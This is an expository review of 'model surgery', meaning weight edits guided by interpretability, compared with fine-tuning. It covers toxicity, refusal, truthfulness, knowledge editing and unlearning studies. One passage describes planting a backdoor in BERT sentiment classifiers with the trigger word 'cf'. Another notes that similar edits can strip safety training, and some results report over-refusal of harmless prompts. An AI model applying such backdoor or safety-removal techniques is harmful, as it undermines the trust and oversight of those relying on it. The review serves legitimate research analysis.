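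SHIFT removes features from the activations, so the autoencoder has to run alongside the model. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used an autoencoder to choose a permanent weight edit instead. He worked with image classifiers, mainly a ResNet-18 that he had fine-tuned on ten categories from ImageNet. The autoencoder learned features from the 512 activations that enter the final layer. To find the feature for churches, Flovik averaged each feature's value over pictures of churches and took the largest. He then changed the final layer's weights:

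w′ = w × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here w is a weight, c is the feature's contribution to the activation that w multiplies, and α is the strength of the edit. If c is 0.5, an α of 1 halves the weight and an α of 2 sets it to zero. If c is zero, the weight doesn't change. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature.

The edit uses one feature and at most 5,120 weights. It reduced the classifier's accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other nine categories. The same procedure worked on a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the features overlapped more, and strong edits did more damage to other categories.

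Flovik did not test a random edit of the same size. He compared his method with a version of ROME and with steering the activations along the same feature at inference time, and both suppressed the category about as well as his method did. It is also easy to make a network forget a category by editing its final layer. Deleting the 512 weights that compute the score for "church" would probably work without an autoencoder.

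A second experiment is more informative because it targeted a feature for towers, which are not one of the classifier's outputs. The feature responded to church towers and to old petrol pumps shaped like columns. Suppressing it made the classifier worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because churches have other distinctive parts, such as stained glass. It also made the classifier slightly better at recognising chain saws, which was unexpected given the feature's name.

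Flovik also estimated how strong an edit has to be before a category's score for a given picture falls to zero:

α_crit ≈ z / R

z is the score without its bias, which is a sum of weights times activations. R is the same sum with each term multiplied by |c|. If z is 10 and R is 4, the threshold is about 2.5. A low threshold means that the classifier relies heavily on that one feature. The approximation was reasonable for the ResNet but poor for the vision transformer.

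The thresholds depended on how Flovik had trained the classifier. When he fine-tuned it on batches of 8 to 16 pictures, he could suppress every category. With batches of 64 to 128, even strong edits failed to suppress some categories. He suspects that large batches produce more entangled features. If so, a method that works on one model may fail on another with the same architecture.

### Lowering toxicity

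Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Model Surgery*, use the term for one particular method, which they applied mainly to LLaMA2-7B. They trained a linear probe to tell toxic text from non-toxic text using the model's last-layer activations, and it classified 89.75 per cent of new examples correctly. The probe gave them a direction for toxicity in those activations.

They then looked for neurons to edit. In LLaMA2, each feed-forward neuron has a set of gate weights that largely determine whether it fires. The model has 352,256 such neurons, and Wang and colleagues selected the 16,384 whose gate weights pointed most nearly in the opposite direction to p. These neurons tend to stay quiet when the text is toxic. To make them fire, the researchers added the toxicity direction to their gate weights:

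w′ = w + αp

Suppose a neuron's gate weights are (−0.5, 1), p is (1, 0) and α is 0.9. The new weights are (0.4, 1). For a toxic activation of (1, 0), the gate's input rises from −0.5 to 0.4, so the neuron switches on. For an activation of (0, 1), which is unrelated to toxicity, the input stays at 1.

The edit is meant to activate neurons that are normally inactive on toxic text, so that they push the model towards other text. The edited neurons fired much more on toxic prompts and about as often as before on maths problems, but Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the method works. The more obvious approach, subtracting p from the neurons most closely aligned with it, worked less well.

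The edit changed 67 million parameters, about 1 per cent of the model. The table compares the edit with the paper's baselines. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The task-vector method adds a multiple of the weight changes from fine-tuning. The first two columns are toxicity scores in per cent, and general ability is the average score on four tests of maths, reasoning, knowledge and question answering. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

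| | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | General ability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Model surgery | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 6.67 |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.6 | 73.5 | 35.6 | 6.16 |
| Toxic direction subtracted at inference | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.76 |
| Task vector | 17.3 | 73.1 | 31.5 | 7.69 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 34.4 | 86.7 | 22.9 | 10.5 |
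| Selected neurons activated at inference | 38.9 | 71.9 | 34.2 | 6.84 |

Surgery had the lowest toxicity on both tests. DPO came close on the first and preserved general ability slightly better. The LoRA result is a weak baseline, because the training data contained toxic text with the label "non-toxic", as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Surgery took half an hour and DPO took 6.9 hours. (The paper says that surgery is 4.8 times faster than standard fine-tuning, but its own timings for LoRA make it almost 14 times faster.)

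Wang and colleagues ran two controls. When they added a random vector to the selected neurons, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only from 51.4 to 41.2 per cent, so the direction matters a great deal. When they added the real direction to randomly chosen neurons, toxicity fell to 15.0 per cent, which is nearly four-fifths of the full improvement. On ToxiGen, however, using random neurons gave only about an eighth of the full improvement. Careful selection of neurons therefore made a large difference on ToxiGen but only a modest one on RealToxicityPrompts.

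The effect also depended on which layers the edited neurons were in. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited made almost no difference, but leaving the second quarter unedited raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 5.2 to 23.1 per cent.

The method also changed other behaviours. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it raised the refusal rate for prompts designed to get past safety training from 64.6 to 77.4 per cent, while general ability fell by 1 point. In the base model, it raised the share of positive replies to gloomy prompts from 36.4 to 54.8 per cent, and general ability fell by 1.9 points. The researchers also applied edits in sequence. After detoxifying the model, they made its replies more negative, and toxicity stayed at 5.4 per cent. After two edits, general ability was 2.7 points below its original level.

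The edit was less effective on the larger LLaMA2-70B, where ToxiGen toxicity fell only from 84.2 to 67.7 per cent. All of these models date from 2023. LLaMA2-7B solved only 14.6 per cent of the maths problems before the edit, so its score could not have fallen far even if the edit had damaged its ability to do maths.

### Refusal, truthfulness and shorter reasoning

Later work on stronger models gives a better idea of the drawbacks. Sun and colleagues first calculate a steering vector for each attention and feed-forward block. Each vector is the difference between the block's average output over responses that show the desired behaviour and its average output over responses that don't. Glass and colleagues' brevity direction is also a difference between two averages. Sun and colleagues use the vectors to choose which attention heads and neurons to edit, and by how much, instead of adding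 the vectors to the activations.

Let W be the output weights of one head or neuron, and let v be the steering direction for its block, scaled to length 1. The edit is

W′ = W + λvkᵀ

where λ sets the strength and k is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. If r is the length of Wᵀv before scaling, the output for an input h becomes

W′h = Wh + (λ / r)(v · Wh)v

The edit therefore multiplies the part of the output along v by 1 + λ/r and leaves the rest unchanged. Glass and colleagues scaled their direction in the same way, but here each head and neuron has its own gain.

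To set λ, Sun and colleagues calculate g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output. A positive g means that the component usually supports the behaviour, and a negative one means that it opposes it. Then

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α are settings that they choose by trying many combinations for each model and behaviour. If ρ is 0.2 and α is 0.8, the threshold ρα is 0.16 and the divisor is 0.04. A head with a g of 0.20 gets a λ of 1, and one with −0.18 gets −0.5. A head with 0.10 falls below the threshold and stays unedited.

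The table shows some of the results, in per cent. The first three rows show refusal rates for harmful requests after automated attacks, and the last row shows how often the model preferred a true answer to a plausible false one. Ability is the average score on tests of maths, programming and common sense.

| | Behaviour before | Behaviour after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
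| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, refusal | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, refusal | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusal | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, truthfulness | 40.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 62.7 |

The Qwen model lost almost none of its measured ability, while the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA lost nearly a third. Ordinary steering at a moderate strength made the LLaMA model refuse 78.9 per cent of the requests and left its ability at 48.1 per cent, a result some developers would prefer.

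A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. On harmless prompts that look suspicious, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate rose from 60.1 to 66.4 per cent after the edit. Steering strong enough to bring its refusal rate on harmful requests to 80.1 per cent raised its rate on the harmless prompts to 76.0 per cent. The edit was therefore more selective than steering, though the model already refused far too many of these harmless prompts before the edit.

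For the truthfulness edit, the researchers calculated the steering vector from responses labelled by another language model, QwQ-32B. When they used Claude Opus 4.6 for the labels, with the same settings, truthfulness rose to 50.6 per cent instead of 53.1, but ability no longer fell. Small differences in the examples can evidently change how much an edit reduces ability.

Sun and colleagues shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking using a steering vector, which they found by comparing the model's activations on its shortest and longest solutions to school maths problems. Their edit cut average reasoning on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens. It also cut reasoning about programming from 4,324 to 3,322 tokens, even though the vector came only from maths problems. They describe accuracy as comparable, but the edit seems to have hurt the model on the hardest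 questions. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the edited model scored 44.4 per cent, while a variant that shortened reasoning less scored 67.5 per cent.

The edits for refusal and truthfulness fell mostly on a small number of attention heads, while the edit for reasoning length was spread over many neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues report this pattern but not the number of components they changed, and they did not edit a random selection of the same size for comparison. In their closest control, they removed the threshold, so that every component was changed to some degree. This badly damaged LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which refused 0.05 per cent of the harmful requests and whose ability fell to 6.3 per cent. The result is good evidence for leaving most components alone, but weaker evidence that the method picks the right ones to edit.

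Feed-forward neurons cannot compare tokens, so *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) argues that they can only transform or stabilise a safety signal already in the residual stream, which would explain why attention heads are important for refusal. Its method finds such neurons by measuring how far their output extends along a refusal direction, then scales their weights together with those of selected heads. The division between heads and neurons is probably less strict than this suggests, since a neuron could still respond to a harmful word at its own position.

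### Installing refusal by deletion

Several of these experiments did not compare their edits with a random edit of the same size. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) made that comparison central to *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They set whole rows of weight matrices to zero in both attention and feed-forward blocks, without any further training. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, so zeroing the row and its bias makes that number zero for every input.

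One study tested whether the scores that researchers use to choose components identify the right ones, starting with general language ability. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the researchers zeroed the 30 per cent of rows that each method ranked as least important. Ranking rows by average activation gave nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128, but the model's perplexity after the edit was 139,874, which means that the method had ranked vital rows as unimportant. Integrated gradients, which estimates a row's effect from the slope of the output, gave a less consistent ranking, but perplexity after the edit was 97.8.

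To find rows involved in refusal, Eswar and colleagues paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones. They calculated how much each row affected the model's tendency to refuse, measured at the end of the prompt, and compared the two prompts in each pair so that rows that mattered equally for both cancelled out. They then zeroed the selected rows in four instruction-tuned models and tested them on five categories of harm.

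The models came to refuse nearly all requests in two of the categories, hate and crime, while still answering most harmless prompts and writing fluently. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer, and refusal stayed close to its original level. Damage at those depths is therefore not enough by itself to make a model refuse. Since the edit only deletes weights, the models must already have been able to refuse, and the deleted rows presumably made answering more likely.

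More than one set of rows can produce refusal. Integrated gradients and a second attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, identified largely different rows, and both sets worked. One method did better on LLaMA models and the other on Qwen models. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that each set is sufficient to produce refusal. That is enough for someone who needs a working change, but someone who wants to be sure that a behaviour has gone would also need to deal with the other sets that can produce it.

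The same kind of edit can also remove a model's safety training, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

### Use by model developers

Wang, Sun, Eswar and their colleagues edited open-weight models that other organisations had released. Developers mostly use other methods to change their own models. Orgad and colleagues write that alignment still relies on fine-tuning and data curation rather than interventions based on an understanding of the model. They cite Anthropic's analysis of activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude as one example of useful interpretability, but this is a way to test a model, not edit it.

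One reported obstacle to wider use is that most methods require access to a model's weights and activations, which outsiders don't have for proprietary systems. Another is that the methods require specialist knowledge, and people without it tend to choose simpler tools.

Large developers have both the access and the specialists, so neither obstacle explains why they would rely on fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a single round of training can address many behaviours at once. Sun and colleagues had to calculate new steering vectors and search for new settings for each combination of model and behaviour, then check each edit for side effects.

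## Does knowing where a behaviour sits tell you where to edit?

Experiments since 2023 have undermined two inferences that researchers had relied on for several years, at least for the most common ways of locating a behaviour. The first is that the place that causes a behaviour is also the best place to change it. The second is that a successful edit is evidence that the behaviour was located correctly.

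Knowing where a behaviour sits may not tell you where to edit, because every block in a transformer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose the early blocks give "Seattle" a lead of 5 points over "Paris", and the block at layer 15 adds nothing to either. An edit that makes layer 15 add 8 points to "Paris" will change the answer, even though that layer did not contribute to the original answer.

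### Christiano's objection to knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (first appeared in 2021), Dai and colleagues claimed that a language model stores a fact in a handful of feed-forward neurons. They used gradients to find the neurons that mattered most for a fact. Setting these to zero made the right answer less probable. They also used the neurons to change a few facts.

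Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, soon objected that the conclusions went well beyond the evidence. He accepted that disturbing about 6 of 40,000 neurons could disrupt recall of one fact. But removing them lowered the probability of the right answer by only 40 per cent, so they did not seem to hold all the model's information about that fact.

Christiano also doubted that the neurons did nothing else. Removing them lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4 per cent, which Dai and colleagues described as almost no change. Christiano thought this was a lot for 0.02 per cent of the neurons, since the model had trained with 10 per cent of them switched off at random and should still work in that state. He estimated that if the probability kept falling at the same rate, removing 10 per cent would cut it by a factor of 50. Compounding the rounded figures gives a factor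 of about 7.

He was even more sceptical about the edits. He saw no evidence that they worked reliably, that they left other behaviour alone, or that editing different neurons would have worked less well. He could find only three examples, apparently hand-picked. In each, the model's answer changed from a wrong one to a right one that it was probably already fairly likely to give.

Later work supports him on reliability. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. They also applied the method to grammar and found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less probable, including some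 that the search had not used, such as "several". But such edits reversed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices between a right and a wrong form.

The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which is neither singular nor plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Christiano's suggestion that other locations might work equally well took longer to test.

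### Tracing effects and edit success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They added noise to the input, restored the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back, as a fraction where 1 means full recovery.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored the edit by how far it raised that answer's probability:

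rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

If the assumption were right, editing a layer would work best for the facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly less well for facts with a larger effect. At most layers the correlation was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet both methods generally work.

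Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from failures at the last layer. At the other layers, there were few failures for the tracing effect to predict. But the tracing effect was not much more useful on paraphrased prompts, a harder test, where adding it raised the explained variation from 27.9 to 30.3 per cent. It was also no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

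Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong task, since causal tracing measures where a true fact is stored. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task, each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. For each variant, the last column of the table shows the largest increase in explained variation in rewrite scores, in percentage points, that the tracing effect added with any of the four methods.

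| Task | Aim for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gives when noise scrambles the name | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
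| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable even when noise scrambles the name | 3.2 |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it matches the conditions of causal tracing most closely, so it was the task where localisation was most likely to help. Even there, an editor would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always choose an early or middle layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. If so, an edit at one layer can override information the model has gathered at others. They still see value in causal tracing, which helped to show that the last token of the subject's name matters. ROME works better on average when it edits at that token than at others. Their experiments cover short English prompts and two models with at most six billion parameters each.

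Niu and colleagues agree about causal tracing but reject the wider conclusion that understanding a model better may not help change it. They think the understanding was too crude. Meng and colleagues had described recall as a lookup in the middle feed-forward blocks followed by copying in later attention blocks, but Niu and colleagues found that recall of many facts does not divide this way. They argue that anyone editing a model needs to understand the whole circuit, including attention.

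### Edits at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows the localisation was correct. They repeated an earlier truthfulness experiment using Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 attention heads. In that experiment, researchers trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a "truthful" direction to those heads' outputs.

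Wang and Veitch first made the same kind of edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the heads chosen by the probes worked far better, and editing the random ones often had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that truthfulness sits in the chosen heads than it seems, because the direction for each head came from the same activations as its probe. A head with a poor probe may therefore have received a poor edit.

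To compare the locations fairly, they looked for the best edit at each one. They trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers, using the form

new stream = old stream + (a · o) × Wb

Here "old stream" is the residual stream as the unedited layer would leave it, o is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and W is the matrix that writes this output to the stream. Both a and b are learned during training. The product a · o determines how strong the edit is for a given input, and b determines what the edit adds. Wang and Veitch confine the edit to certain heads by setting b to zero for all the others.

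Training these edits on the 16 probe-chosen heads worked about as well as training them on every head in the model. But the same random sets that had seemed useless before often did equally well. The researchers then tried 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five matched the result of training on every head, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

The edits may be less local than they appear. Wang and Veitch's restriction applies to b but not to a, so an edit that writes through one head can still use the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer to set its strength. The result shows that many heads can deliver a change in truthfulness, but it is weaker evidence of how much information each one carries. Location also mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full training.

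The experiment covers one behaviour in one old model, so it cannot show how often a successful edit misleads. But it does show that the inference is unsafe, and that comparing a chosen location with random ones is not enough if the edit favours the chosen one. Deletion is less open to this problem because it has no trained part that could make up for a bad location. Refusal barely changed when Eswar and colleagues deleted random rows, which is still some evidence for the rows they had chosen.

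### Locating the lookup instead of the output

Causal tracing and similar methods score a component by its effect on the final answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes them a poor guide to where to edit. A component can have a large effect because it retrieves a fact, or because it turns an already retrieved fact into an answer. If an editor changes only the second kind of component, the fact still reaches the residual stream, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

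They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and facts about which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays. To find where the models look up the sport, they trained a probe at each layer and noted where its accuracy rose quickly. They selected the feed-forward blocks in those layers, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. For more varied facts, which a probe with a few categories can't cover, they first found the components that write the answer and then the feed-forward blocks that supply those components.

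Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected parts. In one task, they trained the models to forget who plays basketball while remembering the athletes in other sports. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport for basketball players, along with their score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, all in per cent:

| Parts that training could change | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
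|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact-lookup blocks | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Multiple-choice questions show that most of the knowledge remains after edits guided by attribution patching, even though those edits look completely successful on the original prompt. Training the fact-lookup blocks removed much more of the knowledge, but training the whole model came fairly close. The table is therefore stronger evidence against output-based localisation than for localisation in general.

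Guo and colleagues also tested whether the models could relearn what they had lost. They trained the models to give wrong sports for a set of randomly chosen athletes, then retrained them on the correct sports for half of that set and tested them on the other half. On that other half, the models recovered up to 63 per cent of the lost accuracy after edits chosen by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the fact-lookup blocks. However, Guo and colleagues describe several simpler choices as competitive on this test, including training the whole model and training random feed-forward blocks. The test was also uninformative for the more varied facts, where no edited model recovered more than 7 per cent.

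After edits chosen by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, but after edits to the fact-lookup blocks they often could not. This evidence is weaker than it looks. A change to a late layer cannot affect the activations in earlier ones, so the test favours whichever edit comes first in the network.

The multiple-choice results do not have that problem, and they fit with what Hase and colleagues found. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the prompt they had edited. Guo and colleagues also saw little difference between locations on that measure in their editing tasks, but they saw a larger difference when they asked the question in a new form.

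### Choosing layers with a sparse autoencoder

Knowing roughly where to edit may be more useful than knowing exactly what to change. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to try to improve Gemma-3-4B-IT at mathematics, and compared using it to choose where to edit with using it to decide what to change. They liken the autoencoder to a stethoscope, which helps with diagnosis, rather than a scalpel.

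They first fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 3,865 problems in number theory and took the resulting weight changes as a task vector. To choose the layers, they scored every autoencoder feature:

specificity = average activation on number theory / average activation on other subjects

The researchers scored each layer by its most specific feature and added 0.8 times the task vector only to the 14 layers, out of 34, that scored at least 4. In another version, they kept only the part of the task vector that lay along the autoencoder's number-theory features.

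| Edit | Accuracy on number theory | Subjects with a significant gain, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| Task vector in all 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 |
| Projected task vector in selected layers | 33.9% | 0 |
| Full task vector in 14 selected layers | 39.4% | 5 |

The projection kept at most 3.5 per cent of the task vector's size. Using an autoencoder with 16 times as many features did not help. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the features, which describe directions in the model's activations, and the task vector, which describes changes to its weights.

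Their test does not rule out other explanations. The best projected edit kept about 2.1 per cent of the task vector and scaled that part by 0.7, which made the edit roughly 50 times smaller than the successful one. It may have failed because it pointed in the wrong direction or because it was too small to do much.

The evidence for the choice of layers has gaps too. The researchers compared six ways of choosing layers, but none chose them at random. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 removed three layers and left no significant gains, so the researchers concluded that those three layers were essential. But a set of seven layers that also lacked all three produced a significant gain in number theory. The study covers one model and mainly one subject, and a similar attempt on counting and probability had only marginal effects.

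### What a location leaves open

A correct localisation can still lead to a bad edit, because it does not determine what the edit will do on other inputs. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, describe this as an identifiability problem, meaning that many different models fit the same edit. Suppose an editor wants the model to complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine". A model that has learned a new fact about Curie's career would do this, but so would one that answers "medicine" to every question about him. Both give the same answer to this prompt, so the editing method determines which one the editor gets.

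Interpretability can narrow the choice, but Ye and colleagues argue that its findings are usually too ambiguous to settle it. Their main example is MEMIT. It changes what the middle layers output when they receive the subject's name. That can mean "update this fact about the subject" or "give the new answer whenever the subject appears". The table shows how often models preferred the new answer on questions where it was wrong, before and after an edit with MEMIT:

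| Model | Same subject, different question | Different subject, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% → 72.9% | 10.4% → 18.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% → 70.3% | 16.2% → 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% → 75.3% | 13.8% → 18.6% |

The models had mostly learned the cruder rule, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' earlier report that the effect spread to other questions. The localisation was not wrong, since the name helps the model retrieve the fact.

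Settings unrelated to interpretability, such as the learning rate, can matter as much as the location of an edit. ROME and MEMIT use a high learning rate of 0.5 when they search for the new value, and most later methods copied it. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces values far larger than the model's normal ones, and that shrinking them afterwards, as is usual, still leaves them outside the normal range. They lowered the rate to 0.01 and compared the result with MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT that adds three sets of constraints, based on how models retrieve facts, to prevent this kind of overfitting. On Llama, lowering the rate did better on every measure they used.

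They also argue that an edit does not have to produce all of its consequences by itself. They asked edited models questions, as ordinary chat messages, that combined the new fact with something the model already knew. Another language model graded the answers for consistency with the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after an edit with ROME, compared with 6.4 before it. It usually recalled the edited fact first, then used it to work out the answer.

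Most answers scored all or nothing, with 56.7 per cent receiving full marks and 24.2 per cent receiving none. With MEMIT, the average score rose from 47 for the weakest of four models to about 61 for the strongest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that how widely a new fact carries over depends partly on the model's general reasoning ability, which an editor does not control by choosing a layer.

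### Sufficient, necessary and best

To say that a behaviour "sits" in part of a model can mean that the part is sufficient for the behaviour, necessary for it, or the best place to edit. Each claim needs different evidence.

A part of a network is sufficient for editing if some change to it alone produces the desired behaviour. One successful edit proves this, but the claim is weak, because the trained edits at randomly chosen heads also produced the behaviour.

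A part is necessary if the behaviour cannot occur without it. To support a claim of necessity, a researcher has to remove the part, check that nothing else takes over, and look for other routes to the same behaviour. Someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would need this evidence because, as Wang and Veitch point out, watching those heads is of little use if changes in unrelated places can also alter how truthful the model is.

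Showing that a part is the best place to edit requires making comparable edits elsewhere and scoring them all on the same measures. The best place can depend on the measure. Hase and colleagues found that ROME edits to nearly every layer of GPT-J did well on the edited prompt. Guo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and found differences between locations that had looked equally good.

A part can also be necessary for a behaviour and still be a bad place to edit. A model needs its representation of the name "Curie" to answer any question about Pierre Curie. Removing that representation would stop the model from calling him a physicist, but it would also keep it from answering any other question about him, and probably about Marie Curie as well.

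## Does surgery do better than fine-tuning on the same job?

There are good reasons to expect surgery to do better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning learns only from its training examples, so it may need many of them, and they don't determine what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs. An editor who has understood a mechanism correctly may need very few examples, and the change should carry over to every input on which the model uses that mechanism. Surgery might also help where people are poor judges of the output. If raters score a model's economics papers, fine-tuning on their scores rewards persuasiveness as well as truth. An editor who found separate mechanisms for truth and persuasion could strengthen only the mechanism for truth.

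Direct comparisons only partly support the claim that surgery does better than fine-tuning. Surgery was clearly better at generalising a correction from a few pictures to other kinds of picture. Early comparisons also gave it a large lead at changing facts in language models, but much of that lead came from weak fine-tuning baselines.

### The unlit lamps

David Bau, who led *GAN Dissection*, sometimes illustrates the case for surgery by describing how he and his colleagues couldn't get the text-to-image models of the time to produce pictures of ordinary bedrooms with the lamps off. This was apparently because captions rarely mention that a lamp is unlit. In someone else's informal test, DALL-E 2 produced one borderline success in three attempts, and it darkened the whole room in that image.

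Bau's group took a GAN that generated bedrooms and changed its internal numbers one at a time, looking for large changes in the pixels that showed lamps. They found a neuron that controlled the lamps' brightness. Turning it down switched the lamps off in otherwise normal rooms.

However, the edit darkened the lamps without removing their light reflected off the wall. The group also found about 20 neurons that controlled subtler lighting effects, so a convincing edit would probably have to change many of them. In rooms with two lamps, the neuron dimmed both, and the group found no neuron that controlled only one.

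The prompts failed on one kind of model and the edit worked on another, a GAN, which takes no text prompt, so the story is not a test of surgery against prompting. It is not a test against fine-tuning either, because nobody seems to have tried fine-tuning a generator on pictures of unlit lamps, though that would probably have worked.

### Changing fewer parameters

In *Neural Network Surgery* (2021), Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested the simpler idea that changing fewer parameters does less damage. They chose the parameters through training rather than interpretability. Their best method starts by training all of them. At intervals, it takes the parameters that have changed least, resets them to their original values and freezes them, until only a chosen number can still change.

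Overall accuracy can hide side effects, so they also measured consistency:

C = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(s′ᵢ − s̄′) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(s′ᵢ − s̄′)²)

Here sᵢ and s′ᵢ are the model's scores on input i before and after the change, and s̄ and s̄′ are their averages. C is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 reviews wrong both before and after a change, so its accuracy stays the same. C is 1 if it gets the same ten reviews wrong both times, and 0.44 if only five of them are the same.

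The main job was to plant a backdoor in BERT models that classify text as positive or negative. A negative text containing the rare word "cf" had to come out as positive. Every method in this table succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time, and accuracy on normal text stayed within 2 points of the original:

| Parameters changed | Consistency on IMDB (film reviews) | Consistency on SST-2 (sentences) |
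|---|---|---|
| All 110 million | 0.697 | 0.511 |
| 1 million chosen at random | 0.910 | 0.818 |
| 1,000 chosen during training | 0.941 | 0.920 |

Full tuning therefore changed many answers that had nothing to do with the backdoor. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer parameters rather than from choosing the right ones. Changing a million randomly chosen parameters gave 87 per cent of the gain in consistency on IMDB and 75 per cent on SST-2. Choosing the right parameters mattered more for smaller edits. With 100,000 random parameters, the backdoor often failed and accuracy on normal text fell, whereas 1,000 carefully chosen ones were enough.

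More than half of those 1,000 parameters were in the list of numbers that represents "cf" when it enters the model, so an editor could have picked them by hand. This is about the easiest job for model surgery, because "cf" hardly ever appears in normal text. To stop a small chatbot from using offensive words, Zhang and colleagues had to change 5 million of its 22 million parameters. Both their method and full tuning cut the share of offensive replies from 2.2 per cent to zero. Consistency was only slightly better with their method, at 0.390 compared with 0.312 for full tuning.

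### Changing a classifier's rules

The strongest result for surgery comes from *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, which applies the rewriting method that Bau and colleagues developed for GANs. Each example is a pair of pictures, such as a police van on a road and the same picture with snow texture pasted over the road. The edit changes a layer so that it responds to the snow as it did to the road. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned either one layer or that layer and all the later ones, using only the altered picture and its label, "police van".

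The researchers tested a VGG16 classifier, trained on ImageNet, on real photographs of seven kinds of object on snowy roads, such as fire engines and school buses. The classifier made significantly fewer errors after an edit based on the one police van, but neither kind of fine-tuning helped. They checked for side effects on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contained snow. The edit lowered accuracy on these from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, or three fewer pictures classified correctly.

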